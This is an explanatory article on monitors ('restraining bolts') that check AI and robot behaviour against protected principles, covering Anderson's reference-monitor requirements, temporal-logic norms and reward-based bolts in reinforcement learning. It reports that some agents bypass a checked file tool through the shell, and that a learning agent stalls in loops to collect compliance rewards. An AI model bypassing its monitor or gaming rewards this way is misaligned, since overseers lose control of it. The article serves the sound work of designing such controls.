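# Restraining bolts for AI: monitors that check a system's behaviour against protected principles

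## What is a restraining bolt for an AI system?

A restraining bolt for an AI system is a second layer of control that watches what the system does, checks it against principles the system has no authority to change, and corrects the system when it breaks them. This layer is the monitor, and the rules it enforces are the protected principles. The monitor watches the object level, which is the part of the system that pursues the task and chooses actions. An intervention is anything the monitor does about a violation, such as subtracting points during training or shutting the machine down.

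In the broad sense, a restraining bolt is any monitor together with its protected principles and its means of correction. Most such designs go by other names. Shields and ethical governors check a robot's actions before it takes them, runtime assurance switches a machine to a simpler controller when the main one becomes unsafe, and guard models judge a language model's inputs and outputs. In the narrow sense, a restraining bolt is a reinforcement learning technique in which the monitor gives a learning system extra reward for behaviour that satisfies a logical rule. The broad sense takes its name from this technique, although the technique is one of the gentler designs because it rewards obedience but cannot compel it.

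### The name

In Star Wars, a restraining bolt is a small cylinder that an owner attaches to a droid. According to the entry *Restraining Bolt* in the official Star Wars databank, owners install it "to limit actions to a set of desired behaviors". It works with a "caller", a handheld device that makes a droid stop what it is doing and report to its master. Engineers have since built real versions of both the bolt's standing limit on conduct and the caller's separate command to halt.

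The name entered research through *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019), which quoted the Star Wars databank's definition and drew a technical problem from it. An agent and an authority describe the same world in ways that have nothing obvious in common, yet the agent should follow the authority's rules even where it cannot represent what the rules are about. To solve this, the paper combined reinforcement learning with temporal logic, a language for rules about what must always be true, eventually be true, or stay true until something else happens.

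A group at TU Wien in Vienna then extended the technique towards law and ethics. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced rewards for compliance with penalties for violations. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), they made each norm a separate learning objective. Tulcan's diploma thesis, *Built to Behave* (2026), still uses the term "restraining bolt".

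The idea that some rules should take priority over a machine's orders dates back at least to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from 1942. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and it overrides the robot's duty to obey. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, turned part of that law into formal constraints inside a planning program, so that a software agent told to free disk space would refuse if that required deleting valuable files.

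### A robot at a party

De Giacomo and colleagues illustrated their problem with a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot can locate the drinks, snacks and people, move around, pick things up and hand them over. It earns a reward for each delivery. It cannot tell one guest from another and has no memory of who has had what. On its own, it learns the shortest way to bring something to someone.

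The host also wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol. Checking this requires each guest's identity and age and a record of what each has received, which only the bolt has. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could supply this information. If the wine is nearer to the children's table than the juice is, the robot's own reward favours serving wine to the children, so the robot would be doing its only task well by serving it.

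In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the situation as the agent perceives it at one moment, such as the positions of the robot and each glass. An *action* is something the agent can do next. Each action leads to a new state, which depends partly on chance, and brings a *reward*, a number that the designers choose. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a point B and receives a positive reward there, −100 at obstacles and 0 everywhere else.

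A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Its value is the total reward that the agent can expect when it follows the policy, usually with later rewards counting for less:

value = expected sum of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after one step, r₂ is the reward after two, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. De Giacomo and colleagues set γ to 0.999 in their experiments, so a reward a hundred steps away still has about 90% of its full weight. Learning is the search for a high-value policy by an agent that doesn't know at first how the world responds to its actions or where the rewards are.

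A *trace* is the recorded sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂ and so on. Traces matter to a monitor because many rules concern the past. In the standard setting, an agent can act optimally by looking only at the current state. But under the host's rule, whether a guest may have a glass of juice depends on whether that guest has already had a drink, which the current state of the room doesn't show. So the monitor has to check the trace, or at least keep a running summary of it.

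A restraining bolt is meant to limit how the object level pursues its mission, which its reward encodes, to ways that respect the protected principles. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* frames the ideal as a constrained maximisation, which means finding a policy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy the norms.

### Object level and monitor

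The terms "object level" and "meta-level" come from research on metareasoning, which is reasoning about one's own reasoning. *Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja, 2008) describes three levels. The ground level is the world, where actions happen. The object level perceives the world, reasons about it and selects actions. The meta-level receives information about that reasoning (monitoring) and adjusts it (control), roughly as the object level perceives and acts on the world. At the party, the room and its guests are the ground level, the robot's learned policy is the object level, and the bolt is at the meta-level.

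Cox and Raja, however, typically use the meta-level to decide how much an agent should think. A planner that always has a current best plan, and could improve it with more time, needs to weigh the benefit of further planning against the harm from delay. This decision concerns the agent's own efficiency, and the agent can make it without looking at the world.

A restraining bolt has the same structure, with two differences. The standard comes from outside the system, from a host, a regulator or a manufacturer, and the monitor often needs its own observations of the situation. In the party example, a bolt that had only the robot's observations could not detect that a guest was fourteen.

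### From observation to verdict

The monitor applies its principles to labels, which are true-or-false statements about a state or action it observes, such as "this guest is a minor" or "this glass contains alcohol". Its verdicts can be no more accurate than its labels. If it mistakes a tall fourteen-year-old for an adult, it misses a violation when the guest is served wine, and if it mistakes a youthful adult for a child, it raises a false alarm.

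A designer must also choose whether the monitor records what the object level tries to do or what it actually brings about. Suppose the rule is that no minor is ever offered wine, and the monitor stops the robot's arm halfway. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) works through the corresponding case for software agents, where the rule forbids unapproved requests. A monitor that records attempts enters a "violated" state when the attempt occurs and correctly stays there, because the attempt still happened even though it was blocked. But if the same monitor also decides which actions may proceed, it will refuse everything from then on, even bringing an adult a glass of water. Wiping the monitor's memory after every refusal does not always solve this, because the memory may hold something that safety still depends on, such as the record of who at the party has already had a drink.

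Let *u* be the history of actions that have taken effect, *x* the proposed action, and *L* the set of acceptable histories. The monitor checks whether *u* followed by *x* belongs to *L*. *L* must contain the empty history and every beginning of each history in *L*. An attempt that the monitor blocks is not added to *u*, so the robot can carry on serving. An audit log can still record the attempt for the host to read.

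Whoever has authority over the system decides its principles. Only the host may decide that older teenagers can have cider, even if the robot could make more deliveries by allowing it.

### What the monitor can do about a violation

Suppose the robot is taking a glass of wine to a fourteen-year-old. Monitors can respond to a case like this in four ways.

- The monitor changes the reward. During training it adds points when a trace satisfies the principles or takes points away when a trace breaks them, and the robot learns from the total.
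- The monitor blocks the action or replaces it with another. The hand does not open, or the robot goes back and fetches juice.
- The monitor switches controllers. The learned policy loses command of the robot, and a simpler, better understood fallback controller drives it back to the bar.
- The monitor stops the robot altogether, or refers the decision to a person.

Changing the reward affects only what the system learns, whereas the other responses constrain the system while it runs. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't guarantee the agent will satisfy the rules, either during training or afterwards. The agent maximises its total reward, so it will break a rule that is impossible to satisfy or whose reward is too small compared with the reward for deliveries. After training, the bolt still gives the robot a signal that tracks progress on the rule, but it can't block an action.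 The technique is convenient because the bolt needs no model of the world and no access to the agent's internals, only a rough idea of how large the agent's ordinary rewards are. An agent that has learned the rule can also take it into account when planning, whereas one that is only blocked by a veto may carry the wine to the child and then stand there, unable to serve it.

Some would not count reward as a restraint. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that a meta-level alarm must respond to the crossing of a boundary, not to a comparison of expected rewards, and must interrupt the process it governs instead of adjusting its parameters. The paper's reason is that a monitor that works by inference relies on the capacity it is supposed to check, so it needs a monitor of its own, and so on. This seems right for a system that monitors itself, but the argument is much weaker against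 a separate monitor built from different components, which can make reasoning errors without making the same ones. Requiring an interrupt is still a practical way to distinguish a system that has learned to avoid something from one that something else can stop.

Timing matters when a monitor acts on a running system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor for software engineering agents, programs that write and run code on a user's behalf. The monitor intercepts each request to the operating system before the system's core carries it out, so a refused operation never takes effect. *Kairos* (2026) adds the option of holding an effect back and releasing it later. A monitor that can only allow or refuse will sometimes have to decide with too little information, and it then either refuses legitimate work or lets an attack through. Holding an effect back gives the monitor more time to decide,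 but if it then refuses, it has to inform the agent, which would otherwise continue as though the effect had happened.

Switching controllers comes from the control of safety-critical machines. In the designs that *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) reviews, a capable but unverified controller runs as long as a trusted monitor finds its behaviour within a safe envelope, and an assured controller takes over when the safety condition can no longer hold. Stopping the system or referring to a person often happens even later. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) lists human escalation, automatic rollback and ending the session as corrective mechanisms, triggered only after detection. That is soon enough for a deleted file with a backup, but too late for harm that can't be undone, such as a child drinking a glass of wine.

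### Anderson's three requirements

A monitor is worth little if the object level can avoid it or alter it. Computer security met this problem early, and its answer remains the standard against which to hold later designs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the work of a panel for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run programs. Its central proposal was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

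1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, because it gives no protection if an attacker can alter it. It must check every program, because any exempt program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. Someone must also be able to establish that the mechanism works correctly in all cases, since otherwise there are no grounds for certifying the system as secure.

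Anderson described how a real machine, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, failed. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Anderson thought the success of several penetration exercises was enough to show that the system was not tamperproof.

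The same gaps appear in AI agents more than fifty years later. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies Anderson's requirements to agents built on language models and concludes that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. Three command-line agents in its audit checked file paths in one tool but not in another, so an agent whose file tool refused to write a file could still write it through the command shell. Similarly, in the party example, a bolt that checks only what the robot hands to guests would not stop it from setting wine down on the children's table.

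A monitor also cannot establish on its own that it is always invoked. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which presents a gate for agent software, treats this as an assumption that the surrounding system has to make true, most firmly by configuring the network or operating system so that tools can reach the outside only through the gate.

A bolt that meets all three requirements can still allow the wrong actions. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has correctly identified every user, and at the party identifying the guests is the hard part. It also leaves someone else to write the rules. A reference monitor enforces whatever policy it receives, as *From Intent to Execution Grant* points out. If the host enters a minimum age of sixteen instead of the legal eighteen, even a perfectly built bolt will let the robot serve wine to seventeen-year-olds.

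## How are the protected principles written so that a monitor can check them?

A human waiter can follow the rule "do not give alcohol to children" as stated, but a logic-based monitor needs it in a form that it can evaluate at every step of a trace. Someone has to choose the labels that the rule refers to and write a formula that connects them.

### Labels

The rule about alcohol needs only two labels: *alcohol*, which is true when the robot hands over a drink containing alcohol, and *minor*, which is true when the guest receiving something is a minor. At each step, the monitor receives the set of labels that are true, so serving wine to an adult produces {alcohol} and serving it to a child produces {alcohol, minor}. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) admit that assuming such labels are available is a strong assumption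 in many real-world problems, but suggest that object detection could supply them.

Rules about actions are awkward to write when the labels describe only situations, as they usually do in techniques based on temporal logic. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives the example of a driver who must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. Without a label for the horn, one could try to describe honking by its result, which is that the other car is swerving now but not at the next step. But this misses cases where the driver honks and the other car keeps coming, and wrongly includes cases where the other driver corrects course without a honk. Neufeld and colleagues avoid the problem in their version of the restraining bolt by letting formulas refer to actions directly.

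Some labels follow from others through rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C", called constitutive norms. In one of Neufeld's examples, having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The party host might add that putting wine on the children's table counts as serving it to a minor.

### From a formula to an automaton

Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, combines labels with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators about time. The original linear temporal logic, LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, applies to traces that never end. LTLf applies to traces that stop, as a party does. For any formulas φ and ψ:

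- *next φ* is true if there is a next step and φ is true there.
- *φ until ψ* is true if ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that.
- *eventually φ* is true if φ is true now or at some later step.
- *always φ* is true if φ is true now and at every later step.

"Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for saying that ¬φ never happens. De Giacomo and colleagues also allow LDLf, an extension that adds regular expressions. With it, a rule can prescribe a procedure that repeats any number of times, such as taking an order, fetching the drink and handing it over.

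"Never serve alcohol to a minor" becomes:

always ¬(alcohol ∧ minor)

Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. The automaton for this formula has two states, *intact* and *broken*. It starts in *intact* and moves permanently to *broken* the first time it reads a step at which both labels are true. It accepts a trace if it is still in *intact* when the trace ends. The table shows how it processes two short traces.

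| Step | Compliant trace | State afterwards | Violating trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Juice to a child {minor} | intact | Wine to an adult {alcohol} | intact |
| 2 | Wine to an adult {alcohol} | intact | Wine to a child {alcohol, minor} | broken |
| 3 | Crisps to a child {minor} | intact | Juice to the same child {minor} | broken |

The monitor has to store only the current state, not everything that has happened during the evening. Rules that depend on more of the past need more states. For one guest, "exactly one drink" needs three states: none yet, one, and too many. A single automaton that checks this rule for twenty guests needs a state for every possible set of guests who have already had a drink. That is 2²⁰ states, or about a million, plus one for a broken rule. Twenty small automata, one per guest, do the same job with sixty states in total.

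Some formulas don't split up so easily. In the worst case, a formula of length *n* requires an automaton with on the order of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ states. The standard construction first produces an automaton that can follow many paths at once, which may be exponentially larger than the formula. Converting that into an automaton with a single current state can increase the size exponentially again. The designers do this work before the monitor runs, so each step at run time is just a table lookup.

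### Why norms are harder than constraints

The rule about alcohol works like an engineering constraint, because it names a bad event that the trace should not contain. Laws and house rules are often more complicated. The important difference for Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, is that someone can violate an obligation without creating an inconsistency. The obligation still exists, and the law may specify how the offender can make amends. A duty that arises when someone breaks another duty is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. For instance, if the robot has given a child wine, it ought to take the glass back and tell the host. Norms also have exceptions and deadlines, and they can conflict.

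Governatori tested temporal logic on a fictional Privacy Act modelled on Australian law. The Act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying illegally collected information before accessing it is a defence. It also forbids collecting medical information without permission to collect personal information. Suppose an organisation with no court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of personal information, but the organisation never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information is still illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

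He then translated the Act in a way he called naive but extremely intuitive. "Forbidden" became "always not". Permitting something means not forbidding it, so "permitted" became "not always not", which is equivalent to "eventually". The ban on collecting medical information became a conditional stating that if the organisation never collects personal information, then it never collects medical information. The organisation did collect personal information, so the "if" part is false and the whole conditional is true. The organisation therefore complied with the Act under this translation.

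Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation, because "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". They wrote separate formulas for traces that comply fully, traces that comply after making amends, and traces that violate the Act. The formula for violations is:

eventually (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬eventually destroyed)))

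The formula is true if, at some step without a court order, the organisation collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. The awkward case satisfies the formula, as it should.

Governatori had already conceded that his paradox defeats only one formalisation. But he thought it useless to work backwards from the acceptable traces, because people would first have to work out which traces break the law. This is a fair objection to temporal logic as a tool for legal reasoning, but it matters much less for a monitor, which can still be useful if it only applies legal reasoning that people have already done.

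In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) distinguished two senses in which a formula might express a norm. In the more ambitious sense, the formula stands for the obligation itself, so that a trace satisfies the formula exactly when it complies, and the formula's negation means that there is no such obligation. They proved that this is impossible in LTL. If a trace complies with an obligation, it satisfies the obligation's formula. The negation of that formula says that the action is not obligatory, which amounts to a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so the same trace complies with the permission too and must satisfy the negation. But no trace can satisfy both a formula and its negation. They extended the conclusion to LTLf.

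The less ambitious aim is to write a formula that is true of exactly the compliant traces, which is often possible. For "p is obligatory when q", the formula is `always (q → p)`. This is usually enough for a monitor, which only has to check whether what happened was compliant and doesn't have to derive new permissions from old ones.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has no way to mark a rule as holding unless another rule overrides it, so the rule's author must write every exception into its conditions, which is laborious. Neufeld and colleagues automated this work with an algorithm that goes through every possible combination of labels, uses a theorem prover to find the ones that break a norm, and produces a formula that forbids them all. Twenty labels give about a million combinations, but the algorithm has to run only once.

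Contrary-to-duty obligations are a deeper problem. Neufeld uses the philosophical example of gentle murder: you must not murder, but if you do, you must do it gently. A single formula that requires full compliance rules out all murder, so the duty of gentleness never applies. If the formula also accepts traces in which every murder is gentle, it no longer enforces the ban on murder. Neither version captures the obvious view that a gentle murder is better than a brutal one and worse than none.

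### Writing down violations instead

The solution is to write a separate formula for each kind of violation. Neufeld and colleagues took this idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligation in terms of the sanction for failing to meet it. They distinguish three kinds of obligation by their timing. In the table, *t* is the event that triggers the obligation, *p* is what it requires and *d* is the deadline.

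| Kind | Example | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | When the guest is a minor, the drink must be alcohol-free | eventually (t ∧ ¬p) |
| Maintenance | From when the robot lifts a hot dish until it sets it down, the dish must stay level | eventually (t ∧ (¬d until ¬p)) |
| Achievement | Once a guest asks for water, the robot must bring it before dinner starts | eventually (t ∧ (¬p until d)) |

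The maintenance formula is true if the dish tips before the robot has set it down. The achievement formula is true if dinner starts and the water hasn't come. The exact wording of these formulas has consequences that the host may not expect. Water that arrives in the same step as dinner starts is late. If the party ends before dinner, the deadline never arrives, so the robot has violated nothing even if it never brought the water.

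Each exception has its own formula. Suppose the host forbids cider for minors but allows it for older teenagers. The violation formula is eventually (minor ∧ cider), and the exception formula is eventually (minor ∧ cider ∧ older teenager). When a sixteen-year-old gets cider, both formulas are true and the exception cancels the violation. The restraining bolt implements this by giving a reward that offsets the penalty.

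Because the formula uses "eventually", it stays true for the rest of the trace once the bad event has happened, so a simple monitor would keep reporting the old violation and couldn't register a new one. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its starting state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. For example, a robot that has tipped the dish once should still hold it level for the rest of the way.

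Separate formulas also deal with the gentle murder problem. Murder is one violation and brutal murder is a further one, so the monitor can record the first and still check for the second. At the party, serving the child wine and then failing to take the glass back are two violations, so the robot still benefits from avoiding the second after committing the first.

Deadlines are harder to handle inside the definition of obligation itself. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines an obligation partly by the absence of new violations before its deadline, so the definition cannot represent two obligations with different deadlines at the same time. For example, it could not represent one guest's request for water before dinner together with another's request for water before the speeches. A monitor with a separate violation formula for each request can track both.

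When principles conflict, someone has to rank them, because formulas can't decide which matters more. If the host wants every empty glass refilled at once and also wants the robot to keep still during speeches, the robot will break one of these rules whenever someone finishes a drink mid-speech. Writing the rules as separate formulas only shows which one it broke. A strict ranking can have absurd results. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Any trip carries some risk of a collision, so if staying in the garage carries none, the car never leaves. They prefer a looser ranking in which a large gain on a less important norm can outweigh a slight loss on a more important one.

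### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Even a monitor that recognises every violation may be unable to prevent some of them. Firewalls, reference monitors and similar mechanisms watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that such mechanisms can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

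The monitor can judge a program only by the steps it has taken so far. If those steps break the rule, the monitor must stop the program, even if later steps would have put things right, because the program might end before reaching them. Any trace that breaks the rule must also do so within a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have grounds to stop it. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, which protects the file's contents. Its automaton has two states, before and after a file read, and the second has no transition for sending. The rule about alcohol is also a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by halting the robot before it lets go of the glass.

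Suppose a guest has fallen over, and the rule is that the robot must eventually help. If it hasn't helped after ten minutes, it might still do so in the eleventh. The same is true at every later moment, so the rule is never definitely broken while the robot is running. Halting the robot would only guarantee that it fails to help. In LTLf the trace does end, and the automaton then gives a clear verdict, but by then the party is over and it is too late for the robot to help.

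Adding a time limit to a rule can make violations detectable, but it doesn't always let a monitor prevent them. Schneider notes that "no user is denied a resource forever" is not a safety property, but becomes one if the rule sets a maximum waiting time. "Help the guest within ten minutes" likewise has a definite moment of violation. But a monitor that can only halt the robot can't prevent this violation, because the ten minutes will still run out. A rule must be a safety property to be enforced this way, but Schneider notes that this is not sufficient.

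A monitor can't check other rules directly, because no single trace shows whether the system has obeyed them. For example, whether the robot's behaviour reveals a guest's secret depends on what the robot would have done if the secret had been different. Schneider observes that a monitor can still prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages, though this also stops harmless ones. At the extreme, the stricter rule forbids every action, so the robot would obey the rule about alcohol by never leaving the bar.

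*Edit automata* model monitors that can suppress an action the system attempts and insert actions on its behalf, which lets them enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, a shop may require that no customer pays for something without receiving it. If payment comes first, the customer has briefly paid and received nothing, so a monitor that can only halt the system must either block the payment or allow it without any guarantee of delivery. An edit automaton can suppress the payment, wait for the delivery, and then insert the payment. In the case of the fallen guest, it could respond to the robot's attempt to end its shift by inserting a call to the host. This works only if the monitor can do something useful itself, and the guest still gets no help if no one answers the call.

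### Principles in plain language

The host could have stated any of these rules in a sentence. The alternative to formulas is to give that sentence to a monitor that can read, such as a guard model. "Don't let a child come to harm" covers wine, hot dishes and a bowl of peanuts next to a child with an allergy. In LTLf, someone would have to supply a label for each hazard, and the rule wouldn't cover any hazard without one. The work also grows quickly with the number of rules. Neufeld gives the example of a region's traffic laws, and thinks it is not trivial to write a formula for all the cases in which a driver obeys them.

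A principle written in plain language leaves the interpretation to the monitor. Asimov's robots have laws in plain English, clearly ranked by priority, and Neufeld retells the story *Runaround* to show how they can still go wrong. A robot called Speedy has orders to fetch selenium from a dangerous part of Mercury. The law of obedience is weakened because the orders are not firm enough, and the law of self-preservation is stronger than usual because Speedy is so expensive. The two laws balance, so Speedy circles the selenium endlessly. The ranking doesn't determine how strongly each law applies in a particular case, and a monitor that reads plain-language principles needs some way to decide this.

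Governatori's Privacy Act example supports writing the principles in plain language. The lawyers who read the text reached the right answer at once, while an intuitive set of formulas gave the wrong one. But these were experienced lawyers, and Governatori called the exercise a "pseudo empirical validation". It also doesn't show how well a learned model would interpret the same text.

A formal rule always gives the same verdict for the same labels. Engineers can examine it before anyone relies on it, and an auditor can later find the exact step at which the system broke it. Neufeld and colleagues cite transparency and auditability among the reasons many researchers want explicit rules. However, a formal rule covers only what its labels cover. A plain-language principle can apply to situations that nobody listed, and the host can revise it without a logician. But nobody can predict every case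 that the monitor will count as a violation, and a learned monitor may give different verdicts on two scenes that a person would treat alike. For the party, it makes sense to write the ban on serving alcohol to minors as a formula, since it needs only two labels and a mistake would be serious, and to leave "look after the children" in plain language.

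## Can a restraining bolt work through rewards while the system learns?

The original restraining bolt uses a rule's automaton to track the robot's behaviour while it practises serving, and gives it extra reward when that behaviour satisfies the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that an agent can learn to follow rules this way under fairly general conditions. Neufeld and colleagues later found that rewarding obedience can be counterproductive, and they replaced those rewards with penalties.

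### How the bolt connects to the agent

The robot and the bolt observe the same party through different sensors. The robot's reward depends on what it can perceive, such as where the snacks and people are, while the rules depend on labels that only the bolt has. Nobody has to write down how the robot's observations correspond to the bolt's labels, because both come from the same events. When the robot hands a glass to the person at the corner table, the bolt's labels show that a fourteen-year-old has received a drink.

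The bolt holds a list of pairs, each consisting of a formula φᵢ and a reward rᵢ. Every step of learning has four parts:

1. The robot acts, and the situation in the room changes.
2. The bolt reads the new labels and moves the automaton for each formula to its next state.
3. The bolt adds up the rewards for all the formulas that the trace now satisfies.
4. The robot receives its own reward, the bolt's reward and the current state of every automaton.

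The robot needs the automaton state because the room looks the same to it whether or not a guest has already had a drink. With the state as an extra input, it can learn to serve the juice if the guest hasn't had a drink and move on if they have. It never receives the labels themselves.

The robot therefore learns a policy over combinations of its own state and the automaton states. If it has 100 possible states and the rule for one guest has three automaton states, there are up to 300 combinations. Splitting a large rule into small automata limits the bolt's own computation, but it doesn't reduce the number of combinations. Twenty guests with three automaton states each give 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, before counting the robot's own states.

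### Why the robot can do without the labels

The main result of the 2019 paper, Theorem 6, is that learning with a restraining bolt reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on this product of agent states and automaton states. A policy is optimal if it earns the highest expected total of the agent's own reward and the bolt's reward. Any policy that is optimal on the product is also optimal for the original problem, in which the agent can use its whole history of observations.

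The proof starts with a fuller description of the situation that includes the labels, and then removes them. The value of a situation equals the expected reward from the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, a relationship known as the Bellman equation. Current labels could affect this value through the reward or through the chances of reaching each next situation. The reward, however, depends only on the robot's own transition and on the new automaton states. Each new automaton state depends on the old one and on the labels *after* the step. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the labels before the step no longer matter, and they average over the possible new ones. That leaves:

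v(q, s) = Σ P(q′, s′ | q, s, a) × [reward + γ v(q′, s′)]

Here *q* is the list of automaton states, *s* is the robot's state and *a* is the action the policy picks. The primes mark values after the step, and the sum covers every possible next combination.

The argument also assumes that the current labels don't help to predict what happens next once the robot's state, the automaton states and the action are known. Suppose wine and grape juice look the same to the robot, but the bolt has a label for which one the robot is holding. This label affects whether the next handover counts as serving alcohol, but neither the robot's state nor the automaton for the alcohol rule records it. The robot then cannot learn to give children only the juice, and could avoid the violation only by giving them neither drink.

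### The first experiments

De Giacomo and colleagues trained their agents in simulation with Sarsa, an algorithm that estimates the total reward that follows each action in each state and corrects the estimates from experience. The agents took a random action about 20% of the time to keep trying new possibilities. The bolt also gave part of each reward early, as an automaton progressed towards satisfying its formula. Otherwise an agent would have had to satisfy a whole formula by chance before getting any reward from the bolt.

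In the video game Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and earns a reward for each brick it hits. It observes the paddle's position and the ball's position and direction. The bolt, which had a label for each brick, required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. De Giacomo and colleagues attached this bolt to one agent that could only move the paddle and to another that could also fire at the bricks. The first trained for an hour on a four-by-five wall, and the second for five minutes on a four-by-six wall. Both learned to clear columns in the required order.

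Sapientino is an educational game in which a small robot moves around a grid of coloured cells and beeps to mark a visit. The robot received only its position and orientation, while the bolt received labels for the current cell's colour and the beep. One bolt required the robot to visit at least two cells of each of seven colours, with the colours in a fixed order. A robot that could move in any direction made all 14 visits in a three-minute run. Another bolt required visits to all three cells of each colour, and a robot that had to turn to change direction made all 21 visits in an hour.

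The party experiment had two guests, two kinds of drink and two kinds of snack, so the robot had to make four deliveries. Because everyone sat in a known place, the robot could learn from positions alone who should get what. After about a minute of simulation, it had settled on a policy that satisfied the host's rules.

These experiments show that the construction can work, but they are weak evidence that it works reliably. De Giacomo and colleagues set each time limit so that the agent would always find a compliant policy. Theorem 6 concerns optimal policies, but the ones the agent found were generally not optimal. Breakout also seems to depart from the assumption behind the theorem, because the ball's path depends on which bricks remain and the agent has no record of individual bricks. The agent still learned, which suggests that the method can tolerate some departure from the theory.

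### Paying for compliance can reward delay

The rules in these experiments had an endpoint, such as clearing the last column, and the simulation restarted once the agent had satisfied the formula. Many norms, such as "never serve alcohol to a minor", have no endpoint. A robot satisfies this norm from the first step and continues to do so while standing idle at the bar. If the bolt rewards every such step, the robot gets more reward by making the party last longer.

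In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues worked through an example in which the agent is a travelling merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant starts in an area where bandits attack it. If it fights its way out, it can pass a rock and a tree on the way to the market. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells. The rule forbids extracting wood, and the bolt gives *r* points for each step at which the merchant complies. The table compares three policies.

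| Policy | What the merchant does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | Fights its way out, takes only ore and sells it | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey | Does the same but also takes and sells wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Stall | Makes 15 hopeless attempts to escape, then loses 50 points | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

The merchant prefers obeying to disobeying only if the payment outweighs the profit from the wood, which requires *r* > 50 + 100γ⁶. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, *r* must exceed 103.14. But stalling brings five more payments than obeying, so the merchant prefers going to market to stalling only if *r* is below 59.99. No value of *r* meets both conditions. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues observed agents going in cycles to collect more of these payments.

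They considered whether a different discount factor would help, but pointed out that the designers may already have tuned it for the agent's main task.

The exact limits depend on how the automaton behaves after a violation. The calculation removes the bolt's reward only for the step at which the merchant cuts wood. If the automaton stayed in a violation state, as the one for the alcohol rule does, the merchant would lose every later reward from the bolt too, and the lower limit would fall from 103.14 to about 22. That wouldn't fix the bolt, because the merchant could also make a few hopeless attempts to escape before fighting its way to market. With these numbers, doing so beats leaving at once whenever *r* exceeds about 21.6.

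De Giacomo and colleagues' design offers one way to avoid rewarding delay. It includes a label, *Done*, that becomes true when the task is over, so a formula can give its reward only at the end. Stalling would then just postpone the reward. However, this approach needs a task that ends. Also, a merchant that had cut down one tree would already have lost the whole reward, so the bolt would give it no reason to leave the next one standing.

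### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues instead turned the technique upside down. Their *normative restraining bolt* holds violation formulas, each with a penalty, and subtracts the penalty when the agent's behaviour satisfies the formula:

total reward = agent's own reward − sum of penalties for new violations

An agent now gets no reward from the bolt for standing still. In the merchant's small world, obeying is the best of the three policies for any penalty above 103.14. There is no upper limit on the penalty, because stalling only delays or loses the income from the market.

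They tested the idea on a larger map with several dangerous areas, training the merchant for 5,000 episodes (complete runs of the task) under each set of norms. Without a bolt, the merchant took the route with the most resources and fought whenever bandits attacked.

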